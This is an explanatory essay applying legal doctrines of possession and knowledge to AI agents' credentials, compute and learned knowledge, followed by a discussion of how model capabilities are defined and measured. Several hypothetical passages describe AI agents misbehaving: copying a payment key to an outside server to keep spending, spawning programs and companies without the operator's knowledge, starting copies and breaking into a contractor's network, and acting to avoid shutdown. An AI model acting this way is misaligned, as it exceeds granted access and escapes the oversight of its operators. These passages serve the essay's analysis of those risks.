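# What it means for an AI system to possess a capability or resource

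## What the law means by possession

Possession is a legal relation between a person and a thing. It differs from ownership, since someone who borrows a library book possesses it while the library still owns it. Most definitions require some form of control over the thing and some state of mind about it. Courts developed the idea mainly in cases about land, goods, drugs and guns. People now also talk about what an AI system "has", where the meaning is much less settled.

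An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An agent might run on chips that a company rents from a data centre. Its memory, a text file, might contain the password to a customer database, and its model might have learned some chemistry from its training text. Does the agent possess the chips, the password or the chemistry? We can say it "has" all three, but using the same verb makes it easy to miss how different the relations are.

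A model's knowledge of chemistry is stored in its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model turns input into output. The weights alone are an inert file. A deployed system is a model running with its instructions, memory, tools, credentials and computing budget. The operator is the person or company that runs the system and sets what it may use. Copying the weights to another machine copies the knowledge of chemistry but not the system's passwords.

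An AI system's holdings fall under four heads:

- stored knowledge, which is in the weights;
- access to tools, such as a web browser or a program that makes payments;
- credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that a computer accepts as proof of permission;
- compute, or processing power, counted as chips held, chip-hours used or arithmetic operations performed.

No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI system possesses any of these, and whether software can possess anything at all is a separate question. Applying the doctrine to an AI agent is therefore an inference rather than settled law.

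### Control from a distance

Actual possession is direct physical control of a thing, such as holding a gun. Constructive possession is the power and intent to control a thing that is not in one's physical custody. Kagan (2015) gave both definitions in nearly those words in the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Henderson v. United States*, and the case shows why the second definition is necessary.

Tony Henderson was a US Border Patrol agent when federal prosecutors charged him with distributing marijuana. As a condition of bail, he had to surrender his firearms, which the FBI took. He then pleaded guilty. A federal statute, section 922(g), forbids felons to possess guns but not to own them, so Henderson still owned firearms that he could not lawfully take back. After prison he asked the FBI to give them to Robert Rosier, a friend who had agreed to buy them. The FBI refused, saying that the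 transfer would put Henderson in constructive possession of the guns. Henderson asked a court to have them sent to his wife or to Rosier, and lost there and on appeal.

In the Supreme Court, the government argued that a felon who chooses the next holder of his guns is exercising control over them. Kagan thought this confused possession with a separate right of owners, the right to sell or give away their property. Suppose the guns stay in an evidence vault until FBI agents deliver them to the buyer, who alone then decides where to store them, when to lend them and how to use them. The felon has only named a recipient. On the government's theory he would still break the law, and so would a felon who donated his guns to the police. The government had also conceded that a felon may pick a dealer to sell the guns and send the felon the proceeds, although picking a dealer is also choosing the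 next holder.

Kagan's test was whether the felon could use the guns, or direct their use, after the transfer. If Rosier kept the guns at his house but gave Henderson access to them, or followed his instructions about them, Henderson would still control them and the transfer would be a sham. Constructive possession exists so that courts can get "beyond puppets to puppeteers", a phrase Kagan took from an earlier appeal ruling. A judge may ask the recipient to promise to keep the guns away from the felon, and should refuse the transfer if the promise is not believable. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Rosier would let Henderson control the guns. It vacated the lower court's ruling and sent the case back.

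Rented compute is similar, with the data centre in the friend's place. The chips stay in the data centre's building, but the customer decides what runs on them during the lease. That is at least an argument that whoever gives the instructions has constructive possession. The argument is weaker where the data centre can refuse a job or cut the customer off, since an obedient friend does neither.

### Power, intent and the neighbour's key

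The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New Mexico, had held since 2004 that prosecutors did not need to prove intent to establish constructive possession, but Cody Little's case changed that. Little rented a well house, a six-by-eight-foot outbuilding near a gun shop from which a burglar had stolen seven firearms. Officers found a loaded assault rifle in a duffel bag on his bed and a shotgun underneath. The trial judge told jurors that constructive possession exists when a person "knowingly has the power at a given time to exercise dominion or control".

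In *United States v. Little*, Lucero (2016) held that this instruction was wrong after *Henderson* because it left out the intent to exercise the power. Prosecutors replied that the judge had supplied the missing intent by defining "knowingly" elsewhere as "voluntarily and intentionally". Lucero answered with an example. A felon knows that his neighbour keeps a gun in the bedroom, and the neighbour gives him a key so that he can watch the house. The felon now intentionally has power over the gun, but he does not possess it unless he also intends to exercise control over it.

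The court still upheld Little's convictions. He had spent at least seven and a half minutes in the tiny room while police talked to people outside, with ammunition in plain view and the guns on and under the only place to sit. According to his landlady, he responded to the police inventory with "they only found two?" The majority concluded that no jury could reasonably have found that he knew about the guns but did not intend to control them, though one judge dissented on that point. Nearly every federal appeals court requires intent as a separate element, but juries usually infer it from the same facts that show control, so the requirement does little to help a defendant who was alone with the thing. Lucero listed the D.C. Circuit as the exception, where prosecutors need to show only that the defendant knew of the contraband and was in a position to control it.

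The word "power" can mean ability or authority. Flanders (2019), in *"Actual" and "Constructive" Possession in Alaska*, discusses a worry raised by David Mannheimer, an Alaskan appeals judge. If power means ability, children possess the beer in the family fridge, because they know it is there and can reach it. Flanders also quotes a dissenting federal judge who pointed out that, on this reading, a defendant who is good at picking locks would have power over contraband in a stranger's locked box. Flanders proposes basing constructive possession on authority rather than intent. By authority he means a legal right over the object or the place where it is, or something that works like a legal right.

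The two remedies give the same result for the neighbour with the key, but they differ on a person who can reach a thing, has no right to it and intends to take it. Read literally, Lucero's wording could mean that he possesses the thing before he moves, while on Flanders's account he possesses nothing until he takes it. Federal courts side with Lucero here, and Flanders was proposing a jury instruction for only one state, but the disagreement still matters for AI agents. A skilled agent might be able to get into many accounts by guessing or stealing credentials. If ability and intent were enough for possession, the agent would possess more as it became more skilled. Under an authority test, it would possess only the accounts that the operator had opened to it.

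Having a key also doesn't settle much about possession by itself. In one of Flanders's examples, a woman pays for drugs and receives the key to a storage locker, but police arrest her before she opens it. In the Missouri case behind the example, the court held that constructive possession was at least a question for the jury. Her key and the neighbour's key both open a door with contraband behind it, but the two people got their keys for different purposes. A password in an agent's memory raises the same problem, because whether the agent holds the password and whether it possesses what the password unlocks are separate questions.

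### Knowing what one has

In property law, a person can possess things without knowing about them. For example, someone who takes charge of a suitcase and intends to keep others out of it also possesses its contents. Criminal courts usually require knowing possession, which means that the person knows the thing is there and, for many offences, what kind of thing it is. Knowing possession can be actual or constructive.

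Lord Diplock (1974) defined possession in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Brooks*, a decision of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Jamaica. He wrote that, in the ordinary use of the word, a person possesses "whatever is, to one's knowledge, physically in one's custody or under one's physical control". He did not think this settled every case. Moe (1984), in *Flores v. Wright*, quotes him as saying that the mental side of a possession offence is "finely balanced" and depends on the wording and policy of each statute.

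The question is hardest when a person knows that he has a packet but is wrong about what is in it. Louis Beaver and his brother Max sold a package of heroin to an undercover police officer in Toronto in 1954. Max carried it, but the brothers were acting together, so a jury could treat Max's possession as Louis's too. There was evidence that Louis believed the package contained sugar of milk, but the trial judge told the jury that this belief was irrelevant. In *Beaver v. The Queen*, Cartwright (1957) tested that instruction in the Supreme Court of Canada with a simpler example. A man asks a druggist for baking soda and gets a sealed packet that contains heroin. He takes it home and puts it in his bathroom cupboard. He clearly possesses the packet, but is he guilty of possessing heroin?

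The trial judge's view had support from courts in three provinces, which had read the drug statute as an absolute prohibition, partly by analogy with English law on unsound meat, under which a butcher is guilty however careful he was. Cartwright rejected the analogy. He reasoned that a butcher holds out his meat as fit to eat, and the law turns that personal duty into a public one. The drug statute, by contrast, made conduct that Parliament regarded as harmful in itself a serious crime, with up to seven years in prison. For such a crime, he required a guilty mind unless Parliament had clearly removed that requirement. Two judges dissented. The majority overturned the conviction for possession but not the one for selling, because the selling offence also covered any substance that the seller held out to be a drug.

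A decade later, England's House of Lords reached the opposite conclusion. It held in *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968) that prosecutors had only to prove that the accused knew the thing existed. It was generally no defence that he mistook it for scent. The same person may therefore possess something under one country's law but not another's, so anyone who applies "the legal test of possession" to AI has to say which test they mean.

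Proof of knowledge is mostly circumstantial. *Patricia Henry v R* (Morrison, 2011) concerned an airline supervisor at Montego Bay who took two suitcases containing ganja from a porter, printed tags for them in a passenger's name and sent them down the conveyor belt. Handling them for that short time was enough to establish control. The evidence of knowledge was that she had admitted in a statement that she was aware of contraband, the porter had told her that one bag "had a little something in it", and she had charged nothing for the excess weight and thrown away the claim tags.

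Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can still count as knowing it. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. The car had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. Jewell testified that he did not know the drugs were there. The jury could have believed him but concluded that he did not know only because he had avoided looking in a compartment he knew about. In *United States v. Jewell*, Browning (1976) held for a majority of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that such a man acts "knowingly". He reasoned that people commonly say they know things they are not certain of, so a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true and deliberately avoids confirming it. If the law required certainty, drug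 couriers could defend themselves by not checking what they carried.

Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented with three colleagues. He accepted that awareness of a high probability can amount to knowledge, but objected that the trial judge had not told the jury about that requirement, or that Jewell must be acquitted if he actually believed the car contained no drugs. The high-probability requirement protects, for example, a child on holiday in Mexico who decides to carry home a gift-wrapped package from his mother without learning what is inside. Kennedy's safeguards have since become part of standard practice. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model instruction for trial judges, requires both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the truth, and it excludes defendants who actually believed otherwise or were merely careless.

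These rules are hard to apply to the chemistry knowledge in a model's weights, because nobody put it there as a separate item and the operator may have no list of what the model learned. Courts have faced a related problem with deleted computer files. An operator who never suspected that a model had learned anything dangerous resembles the man with the baking soda, while one who has strong reason to suspect it, and chooses not to test because of that, is closer to Jewell.

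### Limits on having and limits on doing

Section 922(g) prohibits felons from possessing guns. Congress passed it, as Kagan noted, for fear that felons would use guns irresponsibly, but a felon who knowingly keeps a pistol in a drawer violates it even if he never intends to fire it. Laws against assault or fraud, by contrast, punish what people do rather than what they have.

A resource cap applies the first approach to machines. It limits how much of something an AI system may hold, use or be able to obtain, whatever the system intends to do with it. An operator might cap an agent at a fixed number of chip-hours a day, or give it credentials for only one database. A conduct rule might instead forbid the agent to delete customer records without permission, and someone would then have to monitor the agent and judge whether it had broken the rule.

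A cap is appealing because nobody has to work out what the system is planning. But the courts could not define possession by physical facts alone. They needed intent to tell the neighbour with a key from a man hiding guns, and knowledge to tell a drug dealer from a customer with the wrong packet. Whoever writes a cap has to decide how much it should depend on intent and knowledge. The words "be able to obtain" are the hardest part, since they raise the same question as the lock-picker. If an agent could break into an account but has not, someone has to decide whether that account counts towards the limit.

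## Who or what would be the possessor

Suppose a travel company sets up an AI agent to book hotel rooms. The company opens an account with a payment service, which issues a payment key, a string of characters that lets whoever presents it charge the account. An employee saves the key in the agent's settings. On busy days the agent runs as several copies at once, all using the same model. There are at least five candidates for who or what has the key.

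| Candidate | Does it have the payment key? |
|---|---|
| The weights | No. The file of numbers is the same before and after the employee saves the key, and a thief who copied the file would not get the key. |
| One running copy | Only while it works on a booking, and only if the software gives it the key or a tool that uses the key. |
| All copies of the model together | Some do and most don't. Other customers run the same weights and cannot charge this account. |
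| The deployed system | Yes. The key stays in the settings when a copy stops, and the next copy can use it. |
| The operator | Yes. The travel company obtained the key, can cancel it and pays the bills. |

Knowledge of chemistry, by contrast, is in the weights, so every copy has it, including the copies that other customers run. The travel company may not hold the weights, because many developers keep them on their own servers and sell access. So people who say "the model has a payment key" are usually talking loosely about the deployed system, and "the system knows chemistry" is mostly a claim about the weights.

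### Only persons possess

Only a person can possess something in law, and the operator is the only one of the five candidates that is a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can hold rights and owe duties. A program is something a person might possess. A company can possess a van or a payment key through the people who act for it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) makes the broader point that lawmakers today always address their commands to human beings, even when they regulate companies.

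Several US states have barred AI from legal personhood by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, and North Dakota and Utah followed in 2023 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's bill became law on 28 April, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, although The Regulatory Review's essay, from June 2026, lists it as still pending. Tennessee's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person". One of the sponsors' reasons was that companies had appointed robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back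 on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported. A Kentucky legislator proposed a bill in September that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

Ohio's House Bill 469 comes closest to the subject of possession because it mentions property. Under the bill, an AI system could not own property, marry, lead a business or bear liability, according to a summary for the state's legislators (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill is not law. It had committee hearings on 21 October and 4 November 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*), but the committee had not reported it out by April 2026, and The Regulatory Review still counted it as pending in June.

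Denying an AI system personhood means it cannot legally possess anything. A ban on owning property would not by itself settle whether it can, because ownership and possession are separate. These laws probably confirm what courts would have held anyway. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's statute as a breach of the separation of powers, but a win would only remove the explicit prohibition and would not make software a person in Utah.

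The Regulatory Review essay objects that none of these laws expires or requires legislators to reconsider it if the science of AI consciousness changes. This objection is more serious for moral status than for possession, because companies possess things without being conscious. A legislature could let AI systems possess things, or refuse to, for practical reasons, whatever it believed about their consciousness.

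The law could also treat an AI system as something between a person and a thing. O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating highly capable AI agents as "legal actors", which would owe duties even if they had no rights. By inference, their proposal could extend to possession, since a ban on holding something is a duty. A legislature that adopted the idea could forbid an agent to hold stolen passwords, for example, without giving it the right to own anything.

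### The butler and the agent

English common law used to distinguish custody of a thing from possession of it. A butler who polished his master's silver had only custody, because he handled it on the master's behalf and the master kept legal possession. A carrier who took the silver to another town under a contract did get possession. The difference mattered because theft, in the old sense, meant taking a thing out of someone else's possession, which a butler did if he ran off with the silver. A carrier who kept the silver already possessed it, so judges looked for some further act, such as breaking open the package, before convicting him.

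The travel company's agent looks a lot like the butler. It uses the key on the company's behalf and within the company's instructions, and the company can cancel the key at any time. By analogy, the agent has custody and the company has possession, which explains why "the agent has the key" and "the company has the key" both sound right. The analogy also leaves the operator responsible, which is consistent with some recent legislation. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California law, in force since January 2026, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That law concerns liability for harm, though, and does not determine who possesses what.

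The comparison breaks down when the agent acts against instructions. Suppose the agent copies the payment key to a server outside the company and keeps spending from there. A butler who carried off the silver would have ended his master's possession and begun a wrongful possession of his own, but the agent cannot begin one because it isn't a person. The company arguably still possesses the original key, since it still has it and can cancel it if anyone notices. The possessor of the copy could be the company, the owner of the outside server, who may know nothing about it, or nobody, though that last answer seems odd while the agent is still using the key to spend money.

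It also breaks down when the operator does not know what the agent has. Suppose a hotel's website issues the agent a login that nobody at the travel company asked for. A similar problem arose in old law even with human servants. In 1799 English judges decided that Bazeley, a bank teller who had pocketed a £100 note from a customer's deposit, had not stolen it from the bank. He had never put the note in the drawer, so it had never come into the bank's possession. Parliament then made this kind of taking a separate crime, embezzlement.

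A file on the company's server might be the closest equivalent to the drawer for an agent. If the agent saves the login there, the company may possess it as someone who takes charge of a suitcase possesses its unknown contents. The company would still lack the knowledge that most criminal courts require, and it could hardly intend to control a login it had never heard of. If the agent keeps the login somewhere the company can't read, even the suitcase comparison is doubtful.

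### Agents without a traceable owner

Custody presupposes a master. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers AI systems that may no longer have a clear one. He asks who owns the AI, rather than what the AI owns, and his answer depends on whether anyone can trace the AI to its originator.

Where someone can, Fagan would apply accession, a family of rules that give the owner of one thing ownership of whatever is prominently connected to it. For instance, the owner of a cow owns her calf. In his main example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a program that finds gaps between existing patents, and tells it to "generate profit". Without Parent's knowledge, the program creates a second program, forms a company and sells diagnostic software based on inventions that it never reported.

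Fagan says that natural persons must be at the top of any chain of ownership, so under present law the program probably could not form the company. There is a small gap, because the uniform act on limited liability companies, a model for state laws, lets such a company continue for 90 days without any members. During those days the company would legally possess whatever it held, even if only software was running it. Its status after that is uncertain.

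Fagan then supposes that the law did allow the new company. The calf is a weak precedent, since a calf needs its mother's care and a spawned program can run far away on its own. He prefers the rule for mixed goods, under which the product goes to whoever supplied the more valuable input. Parent built the program, without which there would be nothing to sell, so Parent takes the profits. Fagan admits that the doctrine could also favour the program, because David Hume's criteria for the principal part of a compound thing included a "more separate and independent" existence. He still sides with Parent, because a company that expects to lose what its software discovers will spend less on building the software.

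Arkansas has a similar rule for AI-generated content. Under HB 1876, the person who gives the tool its input owns the output (Mondaq, *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*). The law took effect in August 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Enacted AI Legislation Chart*, 2026). The person providing the input is often a customer rather than the developer, so a legislature that favors accession still has to choose which connection determines ownership.

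An AI system may be untraceable because its owner lost track of it, another program created it without any identifying mark, or the owner deliberately hid the link. Owners can profit from hiding. For example, if nobody can identify the owner of an automated tax-filing service, the government will struggle to tax its profits, and the service can undercut competitors that do pay tax. When an untraceable system turns up on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would still give it to that firm, which was probably the source. In a shared cloud, he would apply first possession, the rule that gives a wild animal to whoever captures it, and the system would go to the first party to gain decrypted access. The cloud provider would not get the system by default, because it doesn't control the program and has no special reason to improve it. If capturing the system would cost more than it is worth,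 or if it is doing harm, governments or charities could pay a bounty.

This would give people a reason to find ownerless AI systems and take responsibility for them, but also a reason to break into other people's systems and then claim that nobody could trace the owner. Fagan acknowledges that the laws against hacking would have to change before anyone could lawfully capture a system this way. Comparing code to wild animals is also a problem because code can be copied. Fagan likes decrypted access as a test because it is easy to verify, since a person either has control of the code or does not. But two captors could each decrypt a complete copy while the original kept running, so both would have the code but neither would control the system causing the trouble.

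### Copies and successors

Copying also makes it hard to count holders. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some of these programs had entered default credentials and used a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen.

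Their answer depends on goals rather than weights. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat the twins as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one, because Anna could otherwise hand all her assets to Betty before a court seized them. So copies with the same weights might be one agent or many, and copies of different models might together be one. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, see the swarm-like nature of frontier systems as another reason against AI personhood.

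Shared goals matter for deterrence, but whether one copy can use what another has seems a better test of what each copy possesses, and it has to be applied to each holding separately. Two copies could have exactly the same goals and no way to pass a key between them. Every copy can use the chemistry knowledge in the weights, but only copies with access to the same settings can use the payment key. Compute differs from both because once one copy has used a chip-hour, no other copy can use it. A limit on each copy's compute also does little if the number of copies is unlimited.

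Legal possessors are simpler to count because they are persons. When eighteen copies work for one travel company, the company is the only possessor, and when two companies hold the same weights, there are two. Courts can also treat people who act together as sharing possession, as with the Beaver brothers.

There seems to be no settled rule for what happens to an AI system's holdings when its operator replaces one model with another, but the parts of a deployed system suggest an answer. The old model's knowledge goes with its weights, and the new model brings its own. The payment key stays in the settings, and the rented chips stay on lease. The operator's legal position doesn't change, just as a master still possessed his silver when one butler replaced another.

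Replacing an AI system's model can matter a great deal in practice, because the new model starts with permissions that someone chose for the old one. A spending key that was fairly harmless with a clumsy model may be dangerous with a skilled one, even though nobody has given the system any new credentials. A copy of the old model that is still running with the key can also keep spending money, so the company has to cancel the key as well as switch models.

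The old weights may survive too. Arbel and colleagues note that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because of the risks when models act to avoid shutdown. They point out that this commitment will not have the desired effect if the agent with the goals is a single conversation or a group of copies. An archived model still possesses its stored knowledge, but it has no tools, keys or compute until someone runs it again.

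### Control without personhood

Many of these puzzles come from looking for a legal possessor. A narrower, functional question is what the system can do with the thing and what would stop it. Answering it doesn't require a view on personhood. Tennessee can exclude software from the word "person" without stopping a travel company's software agent in Nashville from booking a room. The payment service in the example accepts the key from whoever presents it. Fagan cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern for the similar point that banks could let accounts trade with each other on proof of a passcode, without requiring a person's or company's name on each account.

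An engineer could check this by putting a few dollars in a test account and seeing whether the system can spend them, whether a second copy can too, and whether either still can after she cancels the key. The same test works for the agent that copied its key to an outside server. If payments from that server go through, the system there can spend the company's money, even if a lawyer would conclude that nobody possesses the copied key.

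Fagan remarks in passing that possession is "generally synonymous with ability". The functional question comes close to treating it that way, but the criminal cases do not, as the neighbour's key example shows. A test of control shows what the system can use but not who should answer for it, and a court cannot usefully fine a program that owns nothing. A resource cap therefore needs both a functional measure of what the system can use and a legal person with the duty to keep that amount below the limit. Arbel and colleagues would supply that person by creating companies that humans own and AI systems run, and every official act would have a digital certificate.

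The legal and functional answers can also differ in the other direction. The travel company may possess a hundred keys in a vault that its agent cannot open. An inventory of the company's holdings should include them all, but a cap on the agent would not need to count them unless the agent could gain access to the vault.

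## When a model counts as having a capability

Whether the travel company's agent could get into that vault depends partly on what its model can do. Developers usually study this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores are hard to interpret because a model that gets every question wrong may lack the ability, or may have refused to answer or misread the format, while one that gets them all right may have seen the answers during training.

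Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of a capability only if the evaluator has a theory of what being capable means, and that most evaluators never state theirs. Evaluators usually assume a theory from human testing, in which a score is the true ability plus random error, so averaging over enough questions reveals the ability. Jo and Wilson object that models' errors are systematic rather than random, because a model's answers shift with the wording of a question, the software settings and the rest of the conversation. An average over one fixed set of wordings can therefore be wrong in the same direction every time. Jo and Wilson compare several theories without claiming that any is correct.

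### Succeeding if it tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model can do something if "trying" to do it would reliably lead to success. They develop this theory from an example about a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

To test Kevin, someone has to choose some vases and decide what counts as a right answer. Harding and Sharadin use the term "operationalisation construct" for a way to generate test cases together with a success condition for each case. If the ability is adding two-digit numbers, the test cases are pairs of those numbers, and the model succeeds if its output equals their sum. A badly chosen construct measures something other than the intended ability. If all the vases come from the Yuan dynasty, Kevin's results are weak evidence of his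 ability with Ming vases unless the two kinds are similar enough.

The tester also has to settle the background conditions, such as the lighting and whether Kevin may pick the vases up. With a language model, it is less obvious what counts as the test subject and what counts as a condition. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this function, which the weights and the architecture determine. They count everything else as a background condition, including the prompt, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, the content filters and any tools that act on the output.

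They treat only the core function as the model because it stays the same while evaluators vary prompts and settings from test to test. They admit that this is largely a convention. If the surrounding software becomes very complex, for instance by chaining many calls to a language model, they would treat the whole arrangement as a new model.

On a simple definition, which Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners already hold, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. This definition rightly disregards failures caused by a bad prompt, just as Kevin doesn't lose his ability in a dark room. But it also counts coincidental successes as abilities. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs the correct answer without adding the numbers.

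High test scores have misled researchers about what models can do. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset used to test causal reasoning.

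Harding and Sharadin exclude these cases by adding the word "try". On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds across the test cases when it tries. A model counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

An evaluator can check whether a model is trying in this sense by changing the input, so the notion doesn't require the model to have intentions. If a model is trying to add, its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that always outputs 57 fails this check because its answer doesn't change with the numbers. A model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 fails because its answer may change when only the wording does. A model can try and fail, for instance if it responds to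 the right features of the question but makes mistakes in carrying.

The evaluator runs many test cases under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs where the model wasn't trying. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the result doesn't mean much if the evaluator discards nearly everything. The check also can't separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and it is hard to apply to a task like translation, where almost any change in wording should change the answer. For such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest examining the model's internal computations.

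Even so, the distinction between trying and succeeding is useful for interpreting refusals. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, for example to stop them from producing hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly reduces how often a model tries and leaves the ability in place, since clever prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. By contrast, asking a model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying.

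### When trying is impossible

Philosophers have long defended conditional accounts of human ability, on which a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes the best-known counterexample, which Keith Lehrer gave in 1968. Someone offers a man a bowl of candy that includes red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he seems unable to take one even though the conditional is true.

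The equivalent for a model would be safety training that worked perfectly, so that the model never tried to produce hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin concede that their analysis might imply that the model still has it, since it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

They borrow a reply from *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016). On that account, "John can swim across the river" means that there is some action practically available to John such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. No action practically available to the man with the aversion would lead to his taking a red candy, so the account correctly implies that he lacks the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account is incomplete because it doesn't explain what makes an action practically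 available. An available action sounds a lot like one that the person is able to do, and ability is what the account was supposed to explain.

For language models, Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. An evaluator can estimate that probability, which nobody can do for the man and his candy. But this makes availability a matter of degree. The standard way of turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero chance, so no text is completely unavailable unless the software discards unlikely tokens. Whether a model with a one-in-a-million chance of producing hate speech has the ability to do so then seems to depend on how many times someone can prompt it.

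In another counterexample, a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. She still has the ability to make it, even though it is false that she would have made it if she had tried. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem by requiring reliable success rather than success every time. They don't specify how reliable the success must be, but say that the threshold should depend on the capability. For a harmful capability, even rare success might be a concern.

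### General ability and ability now

A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racquet, can serve in one sense but not in another. Philosophers say she has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which would require a racquet, a ball and a place to use them. Most claims about what a model can do are about general ability, but someone who runs an agent usually needs to know what it can do now, with the tools and permissions it has.

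Suppose a content filter caught every harmful answer before it reached a user. Harding and Sharadin say the model would keep its general ability to produce such answers but couldn't exercise it in that deployment. Philosophers call this masking. For example, a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam won't break when struck, but it is still fragile and would break if struck without the packaging. If a thief copied the model's weights and ran them without the filter, the model could exercise the ability again.

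Abilities can also be narrow or wide. Narrow abilities depend only on a thing's internal makeup, while wide abilities also depend on its surroundings. Two exact copies of a model have the same narrow abilities, but if only one is connected to a web browser, their wide abilities differ.

Researchers can measure how much a model's circumstances matter. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) broke complicated questions about images and videos into smaller tasks that depended on one another. It then tested 12 models on each task, both unaided and with correct answers to the tasks it depended on. On tasks that called for reasoning, this help raised the average success rate from 41% to 72%. Much of what had looked like weak reasoning was therefore a failure at an earlier step, such as misreading the picture. On spatial and temporal tasks, more than 70% of the errors remained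 even with this help, so the models were probably weak at those tasks themselves.

Both reasoning scores are true of the same weights. If an operator connected one of these models to a tool that read pictures well, the deployed system's reasoning score would presumably rise towards the higher one, even though the model had learned nothing.

What a user can do with a model can differ from what the model can do alone. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it by itself. Perhaps the model explains error messages and the programmer does the rest. A model can also have an ability that a filter keeps from the user. Harding and Sharadin leave the connection between the two kinds of ability to other work, but it matters for safety testing, because an evaluator who tests the model alone could miss what a person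 and a model can do together.

### How many attempts?

In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) formally define a model as having a capability if its average performance across a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above some baseline and holds up under minor rewording. They distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or an adjustment to the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training.

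The line between latent and absent capabilities is not sharp, though. Harding and Sharadin note that if a model needs very little further training to succeed, that is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computing power this training takes. On that view, an absent capability is one that would take much more computing power to bring out than a latent one.

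Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define a capability separately for each problem, by the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If that probability is at least 12.5%, they count the problem as feasible, because eight attempts will produce one success on average. If it is below about 2.3%, they count the model as incapable of solving the problem. The lower threshold comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after 128 attempts without a success, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 3/128. They classify problems between the two thresholds as transitional.

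The mathematics of repeated attempts is simple. Let p be the chance of success on each attempt. The chance of failing once is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give a 99% chance. The table compares this with a higher and a lower value of p.

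| Chance per attempt | 8 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8% | 77% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.24% | 2% | 22% | 70% |

The top and bottom rows come from an example by Wang and colleagues. Suppose a problem has five independent steps, and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, which is well inside their incapable range. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.7^5, or about 16.8%, and the problem now counts as feasible. The model may have only learned to do each step more reliably.

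Their experiments support this view. They trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, rewarding correct answers, and then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

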